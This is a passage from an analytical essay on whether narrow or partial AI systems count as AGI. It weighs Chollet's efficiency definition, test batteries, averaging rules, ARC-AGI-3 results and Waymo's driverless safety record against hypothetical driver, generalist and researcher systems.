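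The driving system therefore belongs at the middle level. It can handle unexpected situations, which a chess program doesn't need to do, but only on the road. In 2019 Chollet thought that arguably no AI system had reached even this level, so he did not consider driving a trivial achievement. A car that needed an engineer's help with every unfamiliar kind of junction would rank lower, however safe it was elsewhere.

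The level of generalization of a generalist that cannot do science depends on how it got its abilities. If its designers built or trained each ability separately, it may have broad generalization in many fields and still be unable to learn a new kind of job. If it can learn the new job, it has at least some extreme generalization, and its inability to learn research limits the range over which it is general. The same would be true of a researcher that cannot drive. Chollet regards general intelligence as a matter of degree, so one such gap need not disqualify a system.

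### Efficiency and bought skill

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In simplified form, each task contributes the following amount, and the results are averaged over the chosen range of tasks:

value of the skill reached × generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The last three quantities are measured against the shortest program that can do the task well enough. Prior knowledge is the share of that program's information that the system starts with. Experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalization difficulty is the share of the program's information that the system must supply itself, because neither its starting knowledge nor the best solution to the training situations contains it.

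Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two learners reach the same standard of driving. The quick learner starts with 0.2 of the information, receives 0.3 and has to supply the remaining 0.5, so its efficiency is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3), or 1. The heavily prepared learner starts with 0.6, receives 0.3 and has to supply only 0.1, so its efficiency is 0.1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.11. The quick learner is nine times as efficient. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a real system, for the same reason that nobody can compute K. Chollet offers the formula as a guide to designing tests, including his own ARC puzzles.

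Chollet also separates the system that learns from the program it produces. If the driving system came out of a training process and can no longer learn, it is only the product, and any intelligence lies in the process or in the engineers behind it. He likewise considers a hand-written program that solves one kind of test problem no more intelligent than the paper and ink of a written proof.

Skill alone is a misleading measure of intelligence because developers can produce it by putting their own knowledge into the program, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. Chollet describes a program that stores past situations and, in a new situation, repeats the action recorded for the most similar one. With unlimited examples, it could play any video game well even though it hardly generalizes.

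Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. Within days of its opening to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters. Driving is harder to learn through more training because new situations keep arising on real roads. Chollet cites a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough for a neural network to learn to drive from labelled examples alone. That finding concerned only one method, and the record of driverless cars since then is a better guide.

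Comparing only a teenager's hours of driving lessons with a machine's millions of miles makes her look more efficient than she is. She may learn to drive in some dozens of hours, but she starts with about sixteen years' experience of streets, moving objects and other people. The formula should include those years, either as prior knowledge if we count from her first lesson or as experience if we count from birth.

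More strangely, a machine built with the ability to do every familiar human task would score poorly, since it would have little left to learn. Chollet accepts this, and he doesn't claim that his definition is the only valid one. Someone who cares about AGI because of its effect on jobs could reasonably use another, because an employer has no reason to mind whether a machine learned bookkeeping quickly or could do it from the start.

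### The argument from human drivers

The best argument for counting the driving system as AGI is that most adults in many countries drive and do no science, yet we still call them generally intelligent. The system drives as well as they do, so refusing to call it AGI because it does no science can look like a double standard. The writer Pamela McCorduck, whom Chollet quotes, described a similar pattern in the history of AI, in which critics said a computer was not really thinking whenever it did something impressive.

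One answer is that adults also talk, cook, shop and look after children. This excludes the driving system, but it doesn't explain why we are confident that a stranger who drives well could also learn to work a cash register, yet lack that confidence about a machine that drives well.

Chollet argues that skill is evidence of general ability in humans because they had to learn it. His example is chess, which nobody is born knowing. A person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn many other things. The same inference doesn't apply to a machine, which may have acquired its skill in some other way. He concludes that skill at a task doesn't by itself demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

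The argument from human drivers therefore fails, because it treats driving as the reason we call people intelligent when driving is only a sign of their general ability. A machine that drives could still have general ability. A robot that started driving school knowing nothing about roads and passed its test after forty lessons would give us much the same evidence as a teenager does. But an observer who saw only the finished driver could not tell that robot from one whose developers had produced its skill with built-in driving knowledge or large amounts of training data.

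The reply is weaker against the generalist. Engineers might build one skill by hand, but they could hardly build ten thousand, so a wide range of abilities is some evidence of a capacity to learn. Chollet does not accept breadth as evidence if developers know the tasks in advance and can prepare the system for them. His objection is reasonable, particularly for a system whose training material includes practice for thousands of tasks. Giving the generalist tasks that are new to it and to its developers would test whether it can learn.

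The reply also assumes that adults who do no science could learn to do it. Most never try, so there is little evidence for this, and some would probably never reach a professional standard even with good teaching. If AGI requires the capacity to reach that standard, those people would fail. It would be fairer to require only that the generalist can learn to carry out a modest investigation, as most adults probably can.

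Human intelligence also involves more than learning. A woman whose brain injury prevents her from forming lasting memories may still reason well, hold a conversation and cope with an unfamiliar situation while it lasts. She would find it very hard to learn a new profession, but few people would say she had lost her general intelligence. A machine with many abilities but no lasting memory should be judged the same way, even if it does badly on a test of learning.

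Research is nevertheless especially good evidence of the ability Chollet has in mind. Developers can train a car on most of the situations it will meet, but they cannot give a research system the answer to a question that nobody has answered. Progress on many unfamiliar questions would show that a system can cope with novelty. A single result would show much less because, as Legg and Hutter note, a system can eventually succeed without much intelligence by trying a vast number of possible solutions. An inability to do science may therefore count against a system, even though most people do none, if the system fails because it cannot cope with anything new.

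### Whether people are general

The argument from human drivers also assumes that people are generally intelligent. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, deny this in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that evolution specialized people for tasks that mattered to their survival, and that people seem general to themselves because they have trouble noticing what they cannot do.

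Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. Ordinary computers now play much better than he does, and writing a program that beats him is not especially hard. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it. Chollet, who also thinks human intelligence is specialized, has a neater example. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a flat surface, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules of thumb.

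According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis and Musk hold that the brain is general because, like a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that the brain resembles a Turing machine even in principle. They reply that even if it does, real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

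Neither side's argument distinguishes a person from the driving system. With unlimited time and memory, the computer inside a driverless car could also run any program. Hassabis and Musk need the stronger claim that the brain can learn all these things, and the comparison with a Turing machine doesn't establish that. The reply to them doesn't separate the two either, because every physical system handles only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The difference appears only on problems that actually come up, where the person can learn vastly more.

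Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues quote Chollet's remark that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense" and call this a contradiction in terms. But in ordinary usage, something general can have limits, as with a general practitioner who does not treat every disease or a general store that does not stock every product. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that the wording matters when it names the goal of a field, because researchers who think of people as general may aim only to imitate them.

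Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people cannot. They prefer it partly because adaptability has an obvious measure, which is how quickly a system learns new tasks. They fault other definitions for being impossible to meet, impossible to assess or not truly general. They consider Legg and Hutter's impossible to meet because no system with finite resources could perform strongly in so many environments.

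The driver fails this standard because it cannot learn anything else, although Goldfeder and colleagues would not object to it as a useful specialized machine. The generalist and the researcher could pass only if they could learn the skill they lack and become better at it than people are. Most definitions of AGI set a lower standard. A generalist that could learn to do research only as well as an average scientist would fail.

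"Anything important" also leaves open who decides what is important. If transport is important and pure mathematics is not, an inability to drive counts for more than an inability to prove theorems. Speed of learning has the same weakness, since a system may learn new board games in minutes but never learn new languages. Majumdar's point that someone has to choose the tasks and their weights therefore still applies when adaptability replaces generality.

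### Joining two narrow programs

If a developer combined a driving program with a research program, the resulting system could both drive and do research. In the five-environment example, a combination of two perfect programs would score 3/31 of the maximum, or about 10%, which is the sum of their separate scores.

Alfred Spector, then Google's head of research, suggested that Google's systems would become intelligent if engineers combined the company's store of knowledge, language processing and neural networks, with people continually providing feedback. MIRI quotes him on this idea, which he called the "combination hypothesis", in its discussion of the "Kludge AI".

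A bundle of programs can also show one of the classic signs of general intelligence. Psychologists infer a general factor in human intelligence partly because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. MIRI expects that a Kludge AI's abilities would be correlated too, because more hardware would improve many of its programs at once. This correlation would not mean that the bundle could learn anything new.

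Two of Majumdar's conditions, transfer and composition, are better at detecting a system that is merely a bundle of separate skills. Transfer requires that experience with some tasks improve a system's performance on new ones. Composition requires that a system able to do each of two tasks can usually also do a task that combines them, without needing vastly more time or computing power.

A system that combines a driving program and a research program might be asked to find out why cars skid on a particular bend. It would have to drive the bend at different speeds and in different weather, form a hypothesis and decide which run to make next. If the system only passes each request to one program or the other, it will fail, because neither program can both drive and form hypotheses.

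But if the research program can order the runs and receive the measurements, the pair could do the study, much as a physicist could with a hired test driver. The pair would meet the composition condition in this case, even if neither program had learned anything from the other. So being made of separate parts doesn't in itself disqualify a system. Human brains also have specialized regions, and we don't call a person a bundle because of that.

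Metaculus, a forecasting website, excludes bundles of subsystems that each specialize in one required test from its question about when the first general AI system will arrive. The question requires a single system, integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its answers or report its progress while it assembles a model. By that standard, the joined system should at least be able to explain why it braked on the bend, using information from the program that did the braking.

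Such an explanation is good evidence of integration but weak evidence of learning, since a developer could build the reporting link by hand. It also doesn't expand what the system can do. A perfectly integrated pair that could drive, do research and explain itself might still be unable to learn to cook a meal.

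## Test batteries and what the three cases would score

A machine that cannot learn to cook would probably also fail the coffee test. As MIRI reports, Goertzel and colleagues suggested in 2012 that a robot might count as generally intelligent if it could go into an average American house and work out how to make coffee, including finding the coffee and understanding the machine's buttons. The idea came from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who predicted in 2007 that nobody would ever build such a robot.

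The driver fails the coffee-making test because it can do nothing in a kitchen. The generalist without science passes, since making coffee is an ordinary human task. The researcher that cannot drive fails unless it has a body it can use, which desk work does not require. But a company could presumably build a robot that makes coffee in any house and does nothing else. By Chollet's standard, such a robot would be no closer to AGI than the driver.

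Goertzel's robot college student test is probably harder. A robot must enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree. The driver would fail, while the researcher should pass if it can take part in classes. The generalist could earn a degree that ends in exams and essays if it can learn unfamiliar subjects, but it could not earn a chemistry degree that includes a research project.

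In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) proposed the Turing-AGI Test, which is closer to ordinary employment. A judge designs several days of work that someone could do remotely on a computer with internet access. For example, the judge might train the system as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls and respond to feedback. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. The task is kept secret beforehand because developers tend to tune their models to published tests.

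Ng does not specify how many jobs a system must do. If it must do only one, the generalist passes when the judge picks call-centre operator and fails when the judge picks research chemist. The researcher would probably pass both but fail at remote driving, the one job the driver might be able to do. A single job therefore shows little about generality, even if the judge can choose any job. An expert quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree* suspects that the word "general" means there will never be a single test for AGI. The usual alternative is a test battery, a set of tests of different abilities whose scores are considered together.

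### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its test battery follows Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. The battery has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total, and a system counts as AGI at 100%.

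| Domain | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history and culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, essays and proofreading | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, understanding what others believe, planning and adapting | 0% | 7% |
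| Working memory | Holding and changing words, sounds and images in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information for days | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly and not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting, generating and reasoning about images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, writing, calculating and reacting quickly | 3% | 3% |
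| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models score zero for storing new memories. In one test of this ability, the tester introduces several fictional people and asks about their hobbies after the system has had another 48 hours' worth of experiences. The tester must start a new session so the system cannot reread the earlier conversation.

The scores are estimates, since people have to judge many of the tasks and could reach different totals. The scores are also old, because in August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The battery therefore has no published score for the frontier models of late 2026.

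No item tests research, so a system never has to choose a question or design an experiment. The science questions are worth 2% and test knowledge at the level of Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary-school students take for university credit. A system can earn the full 2% with top marks in any two of physics, chemistry and biology. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI separately from "Recursive AI", which can carry out all the research needed to build better AI without human help.

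The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, worth 1%, is the closest item to research. The system sorts cards without knowing the rule and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule later changes without warning. To do well, the system has to guess a rule, test it and drop it when it stops working, much as the chemist does with her ideas about the catalyst. However, the tester chooses the problem, and the feedback is immediate.

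If the generalist lacks only the training or persistence for research, it could score 100% and count as AGI. If it cannot find hidden rules or revise a guess, it loses up to 5 percentage points, 4 of them on tests of finding rules, which would be enough to disqualify it.

But the same standard would disqualify most people. Full marks for finding rules require scoring at or above the 90th percentile of a human population on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a puzzle test, so about nine in ten people would fall short on that item alone. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the battery, not just anyone with a college degree. A threshold of 95% might be fairer for comparing a machine with ordinary educated adults.

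The battery excludes motor skills and touch because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or moving parts. The researcher's inability to drive therefore lowers its score only if it comes from poor visual understanding or slow reactions, which several items test.

The battery also tests some of the driving system's abilities, but most of its questions are in words, so the system would score almost nothing on it as written. Even with wordless versions of the questions, it might score only about 7%. That assumes 2% for recognizing images, 1% for spatial memory and 4% for reaction time and visual speed.

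### Comparison with a sample of people

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* criticizes earlier batteries, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with people. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

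The proposed comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The people and the AI system do the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools. Testers keep the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. For each faculty, testers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms, which gives a profile rather than a single score.

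The DeepMind researchers conclude that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty does not match the generality of human intelligence. This rule excludes the driver, which lacks most of social cognition and much else. Its implications for the other two cases are less clear, because their gaps are smaller than a whole faculty.

The framework lists research under problem solving as "knowledge discovery", which means generating new hypotheses, experiments and solutions to scientific questions. This is one of five types of problem solving, so the generalist could do badly at it and still beat most of the sample at problem solving overall, particularly as few of those adults would have research experience. The framework lists controlling a body under generation, with controlling a computer and using tools, so the researcher could similarly make up for weak motor control by doing well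 at other generation tasks. Whether either system passes depends on how testers combine tasks within a faculty, which the framework does not specify.

The rule is also harsher than it sounds if "lagging" means scoring below the human median. The framework describes a system in that position as having significant cognitive weaknesses, but most people are below the median in at least one faculty and would fail the same test. If people's scores in the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be about one in eleven, assuming scores follow a bell curve. A lower threshold, such as the level that 95% of people reach, would let most people pass and still exclude the driver.

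Nobody can yet apply the rule to a real system. The DeepMind researchers illustrate it with three hypothetical profiles and say that good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

### How the average decides the result

Hendrycks and colleagues add up their ten domain scores, which is equivalent to taking an arithmetic mean. Geometric and harmonic means give low scores more influence. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, and the harmonic mean is ten divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The table compares the three means with the lowest single score, using invented results from a battery with ten equally weighted domains.

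| Domain scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% in two, 0% in eight | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% in nine, 10% in one | 82% | 72% | 50% | 10% |
| 90% in nine, 0% in one | 81% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% in all ten | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Even with the very generous scores in the top row, which include full marks for vision and speed, the driver does badly under every averaging rule. The choice of average matters much more for a system with one large gap. Compared with a system that scores 75% in every domain, one that scores 90% in nine domains and 10% in the tenth is seven points higher on the arithmetic mean, but three points lower on the geometric mean and 25 points lower on the harmonic mean.

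Choosing between an arithmetic and a geometric mean raises the earlier dispute over whether AGI requires all human abilities or only a broad range of them. Suppose a battery has ten domains, one of which is research, and the generalist scores zero in research and 90% in each of the others. The same scores give an arithmetic mean of 81%, which looks like a broad range, but a geometric mean of 0. The researcher gets these two means as well if the tenth domain is driving instead of research.

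Under every averaging rule, a system scores 100% if and only if it scores 100% in each domain. Hendrycks and colleagues set AGI at 100%, so their definition requires everything in the battery, even though a total such as 57% seems to measure breadth. The averaging rule affects how close a system appears to be to AGI, or whether it qualifies under a lower threshold.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean overstates progress because strength in one domain can hide a complete lack of another. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

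average = (the mean of all the scores after raising each to the power p)^(1/p)

This is the arithmetic mean at p = 1, the geometric mean in the limit as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean at p = −1. As p becomes more negative, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati calculates the average across the whole range of p from −1 to 1 and takes the mean of the results.

This reduces GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. (Hendrycks and colleagues now give GPT-5 a total of 57%, one point below Fourati's starting figure.) Most of the fall comes from the zero for long-term memory storage. Fourati also considers a successor that scores 30% in that domain and otherwise matches GPT-5. Its arithmetic mean would be 61%, only three points above GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be about 55%, compared with 16% for GPT-5.

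The 16% is partly an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean is 0 if any score is 0, but he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, partly to avoid this. If he had chosen a number a hundred times smaller, GPT-5 would have scored about 10%. Nobody can say which number is right, so the exact result is not very informative.

Penalizing gaps makes sense when one ability depends on another. Fourati points to evidence that a weak working memory limits people's reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system scoring 90% overall on their own test but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores along with the total.

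But a gap does not always limit everything else. A deaf adult might score zero for auditory processing and so get a geometric mean of 0, yet few people would doubt that she has general intelligence. The penalty also grows as testers divide abilities more finely, because a narrow skill is more likely to be missing entirely. When Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean to the items within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score in that domain falls from 70% to 19%, largely because it scores zero for adapting to changed rules.

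Fourati also supports his measure by comparing it with results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. He notes that 24% is closer to those scores than 58% is. This is weak evidence, since there is no reason to expect percentages on unrelated scales to agree. A better defence of a harsh average would show that each domain is essential to general intelligence. That would be hard to show for research, which most adults never attempt, or for driving, which a blind scientist cannot do.

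A test can also count passed tasks instead of averaging scores. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage chose ten very different tasks and treated success at eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Failing a task completely is then no worse than narrowly missing it. The generalist can reach eight if two of the tasks require research, but not if three do, so the choice of tasks still matters.

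### ARC-AGI-3

Hendrycks and colleagues give only 1% to adapting when the rules change, and they relate that item to a much more demanding test called ARC-AGI-3. The test comes from ARC Prize, the organization that runs the successors to Chollet's original puzzles. AGI Society says it requires a system to explore unfamiliar environments, much like new video games, without verbal instructions. The system must infer the goal, work out how the environment behaves and plan its actions.

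In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, which is the same for all developers' models, and 99.9% with an adapter made for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize also found that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the 99.9% figure.

The difference lies in the adapter, the software that connects the model to the games. The model receives a request, reasons about it and returns an action, then receives another request. The adapter preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next. Without this reasoning, the model can still solve a game, but it may have to work out the same things again.

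The 99.9% figure seems better for measuring what Astra can do in these games, and the 62.7% figure for comparing it with other developers' models on equal terms. The DeepMind researchers recommend testing a whole system with its built-in tools because people use the whole system, although they compare this to giving a person credit for a calculator. Remembering one's own reasoning seems closer to ordinary human memory than to using a calculator.

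The driver would fail ARC-AGI-3 because it can only drive. The researcher should do well, since exploring an unknown environment involves forming hypotheses and testing them. The generalist's result would help show whether it cannot do science because it cannot cope with unfamiliar problems or because it lacks training or persistence.

A high score is still weak evidence that a system can do research. The designers gave each environment a goal that a player can find, and the player sees the effect of an action immediately. A scientist may wait a year for a result and then discover that the question was a bad one. ARC Prize does not treat a perfect score as proof of AGI.

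Astra's other results show how much the averaging rule matters for a current model. AGI Society lists five scores reported by OpenAI, on tests ranging from very hard mathematics to operating a computer: 97.6%, 72.6%, 59.3%, 57.9% and 41.4%. If we add 62.7% for ARC-AGI-3, the arithmetic mean is 65% and the geometric mean is 63%. If we use 99.9% instead of 62.7%, the means are 71% and 68%.

For these six tests, the set-up of a single test affects the overall score more than the choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean, because no score is close to zero. That choice would matter more if the collection included something the model could not do at all. If driving were added as a seventh test with a hypothetical score of zero, and ARC-AGI-3 were scored at 62.7%, the arithmetic mean would be 56% and the geometric mean 0. The six original scores do not show whether driving belongs in the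 collection.

### Whether scores rise together

A long battery would be less necessary if a few scores predicted all the others. People's scores do this to some extent, and psychologists measure the strength of the general factor that the scores share by how much of their variation it explains. If every pair among ten tests has the same correlation, r, the strongest common factor explains (1 + 9r)/10 of the variation. This is 10% if the tests are unrelated, 55% if r is 0.5 and 91% if r is 0.9.

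AI systems appear to show a similar pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, one by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac and the other by Richard Ren and colleagues, which found that many capabilities correlate strongly with the computing power used in a model's initial training.

Computing power could produce a strong general factor by itself. Suppose ten abilities each correlate at 0.9 with computing power and nothing else connects them. Every pair will then correlate at 0.81, and one factor will explain 83% of the variation. A developer who trained a larger model would see all ten scores rise, even if no ability helped with any other. MIRI expects the same pattern in its Kludge AI.

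Reasoning tests predict people's performance on other mental tests well, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this may not hold for AI. They therefore give reasoning the same weight as each of the other nine domains, rather than treating it as a measure of overall intelligence.

Language models can also show a general factor while completely lacking an ability. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero for storing new memories, although GPT-5 is better in most other domains. If every model in a study scores zero on a test, the scores do not vary, so the test cannot correlate with anything and researchers usually have to drop it from the analysis. The missing ability would then have no effect on how strong the general factor looks.

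Driving would raise the same problem in a study of models that cannot drive, and including driving systems could reverse the pattern. For example, four language models might score 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% on a reading test and zero for driving, while four driving systems score 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% for driving and zero for reading. The correlation between reading and driving across all eight would be −0.94 because the sample contains two kinds of specialist, not because reading makes a machine drive worse.

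We cannot infer from findings about language models what else a driving system can do. Language models learn from broadly similar collections of text that cover many subjects, so more training is likely to improve a model's performance in many of them. A system trained only to drive has no such source of knowledge about chemistry or bookkeeping. More training may make it better at merging, parking and avoiding cyclists, and those scores may well rise together, but the general factor behind them would cover only driving.

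## What driverless cars show about driving and general intelligence

Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its record since then bears on an old disagreement about whether driving well is a sign of general intelligence.

### Two expectations about driving

In a 2013 MIRI article, Luke Muehlhauser warned against treating any single skill as proof of general intelligence, using the example of a driverless car, which a 1960s scientist might have taken for AGI. Because the car uses Google's detailed maps, it doesn't have to work out from scratch where the lanes run or which traffic light applies to it.

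Chess was an earlier example of a task that seemed to require general intelligence but did not. Muehlhauser quotes Allen Newell and his co-authors, who wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". They also allowed that some trick, as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg, might produce excellent chess without explaining anything about the mind, and very fast search turned out to be such a trick.

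In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks used the slow progress of self-driving cars to estimate when AGI might arrive. He agreed that a self-driving car does not need general intelligence, but reasoned that an AGI with human-level abilities should be able to drive, so AGI could not arrive before self-driving cars. Chris Urmson, a former leader of Google's self-driving car project, expected driverless cars to spread over 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that AGI was at least that far off, and probably much further, because he considered driving a very low bar for AGI.

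Muehlhauser's and Brooks's views are compatible. If every AGI can drive but many machines that can drive are not AGIs, then failing to build a driverless car is evidence that AGI is far away, but building one is only weak evidence that AGI is near.

Brooks's use of Urmson's forecast is less convincing. One of Brooks's readers pointed out that Urmson also expected small deployments within five years, so his 30 to 50 years may be the time it takes to replace a country's cars. Brooks replied that early services would operate only in limited areas and would not be Level 5, which proved correct. But the forecast limits how soon AGI could arrive only if we already assume that AGI will not come sooner. Urmson was presumably predicting what ordinary engineering would achieve. If someone built an AGI first, it could learn to drive or help the engineers, and driverless cars would arrive early too.

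The argument also depends on a definition of AGI that requires driving, and Brooks does not always seem to use one. In another essay, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, he proposes two jobs as tests of general intelligence. One is to care for an ageing person at home. The other is to plan a hospital's dialysis ward as if nobody had ever designed one, and he writes that the planner does not need a body. The researcher that cannot drive might do well at the second job, although by the 2019 argument it should not count as an AGI.

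### The claim that driving is "AGI-complete"

Some people go further than Brooks and suggest that unrestricted driving is "AGI-complete", meaning that only a general intelligence could do it. The term is adapted from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if a method that solves it would also solve every other problem in the class.

The forum post *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* argues that it is, using a list of awkward situations. People may box the car in, throw paint at its cameras, or pretend to be road workers so that they can rob it. The road may have collapsed into a sinkhole. According to the post, a car that merely follows rules would be worse than a person at protecting itself from delay and damage in these situations.

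Engineers could probably find a narrow solution to most items on the list. A car can stop when paint covers a camera, and it can treat missing road surface as an obstacle. The argument is stronger if the list has no end. If there are 10,000 kinds of odd event and each happens once in 100 million miles, a car will meet one every 10,000 miles on average. After engineers have solved 1,000 kinds, it will still meet an unsolved one about every 11,000 miles. But if a few dozen kinds cause most of the trouble, the same effort would remove most of it. We would need data to know which case is closer to the truth.

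Even an endless list of strange events would not show that only an AGI could handle them. A car can slow down for anything it fails to recognize, and that one rule covers many surprises. Level 5 also requires only what a human driver could manage, and human drivers get boxed in and robbed too. As the post itself suggests, a machine could handle strange events somewhat worse than people do and still be safer overall because it never gets drunk or looks at a phone.

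The false road worker is the hardest case, because the car would have to judge somebody's motives. A machine that reliably recognized such tricks would need considerable social understanding, but no knowledge of chemistry or bookkeeping. So the argument gives some reason to think that Level 5 requires broader abilities than steering and braking, but it does not show that Level 5 requires all human abilities. Nobody has shown that solving driving would also solve research. A road sign that read "turn left if this theorem is true" would make driving as hard as mathematics, but most human drivers could not follow it either. When a reader suggested to Brooks that true Level 5 needs full AGI, he answered that he was "not so sure".

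### Where cars run without a driver

By early September 2026, Waymo served the public in 14 US cities, after opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). By the autumn it had more than 4,000 cars and had added a fifteenth city, Las Vegas (Clubic, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). California's regulator counted a record 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September. But Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive there (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026).

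Other companies are further behind in the United States or operate elsewhere. Liberal.gr's March 2026 article *Waymo* lists paid services by Pony.ai and WeRide outside the country, a Tesla service in Austin, and plans by Zoox, Motional and Avride to start charging for rides.

All of Waymo's services operate within set boundaries, so its cars are Level 4. In October 2026, for example, the company added nearly 250 square miles across five areas (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, wrote in July 2026 that Level 5 vehicles, which would have no such limits, "do not yet exist" (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026), and the record of the following months shows none.

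### How safely they drive

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those of people driving the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
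| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's researchers calculate the human figures from police reports and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where the cars operate. They count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since busy districts have more crashes. They also raise the human injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

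Without that last correction, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would still be about 74%, down from 82%. A weakness of the serious-injury figure is that it rests on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. Clubic notes that Waymo has driven too few miles to compare deaths separately.

Waymo employees helped write the peer-reviewed papers behind this method, so the IIHS study is a useful check. IIHS researchers examined 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. They found 64, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% below the human rate. The results varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not make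 the same comparison for Waymo's competitors because they do not publish their mileage.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the average for human drivers includes distracted people in old cars, so a new car with expensive sensors may mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. This objection matters here because the driving system is judged against a competent adult, and a sober, attentive person crashes less than average. But even half the average rate of injury crashes would be about 1.9 per million miles, nearly three times Waymo's rate.

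Crash rates also don't measure whether a car reaches its destination without blocking everyone else, which is part of driving. A car that stops whenever it is confused may have an excellent safety record and still be a poor driver. Waymo's safety record is strong evidence that its cars are safe on the streets where they operate, but weaker evidence that they have all of a competent adult's driving skill, even on those streets.

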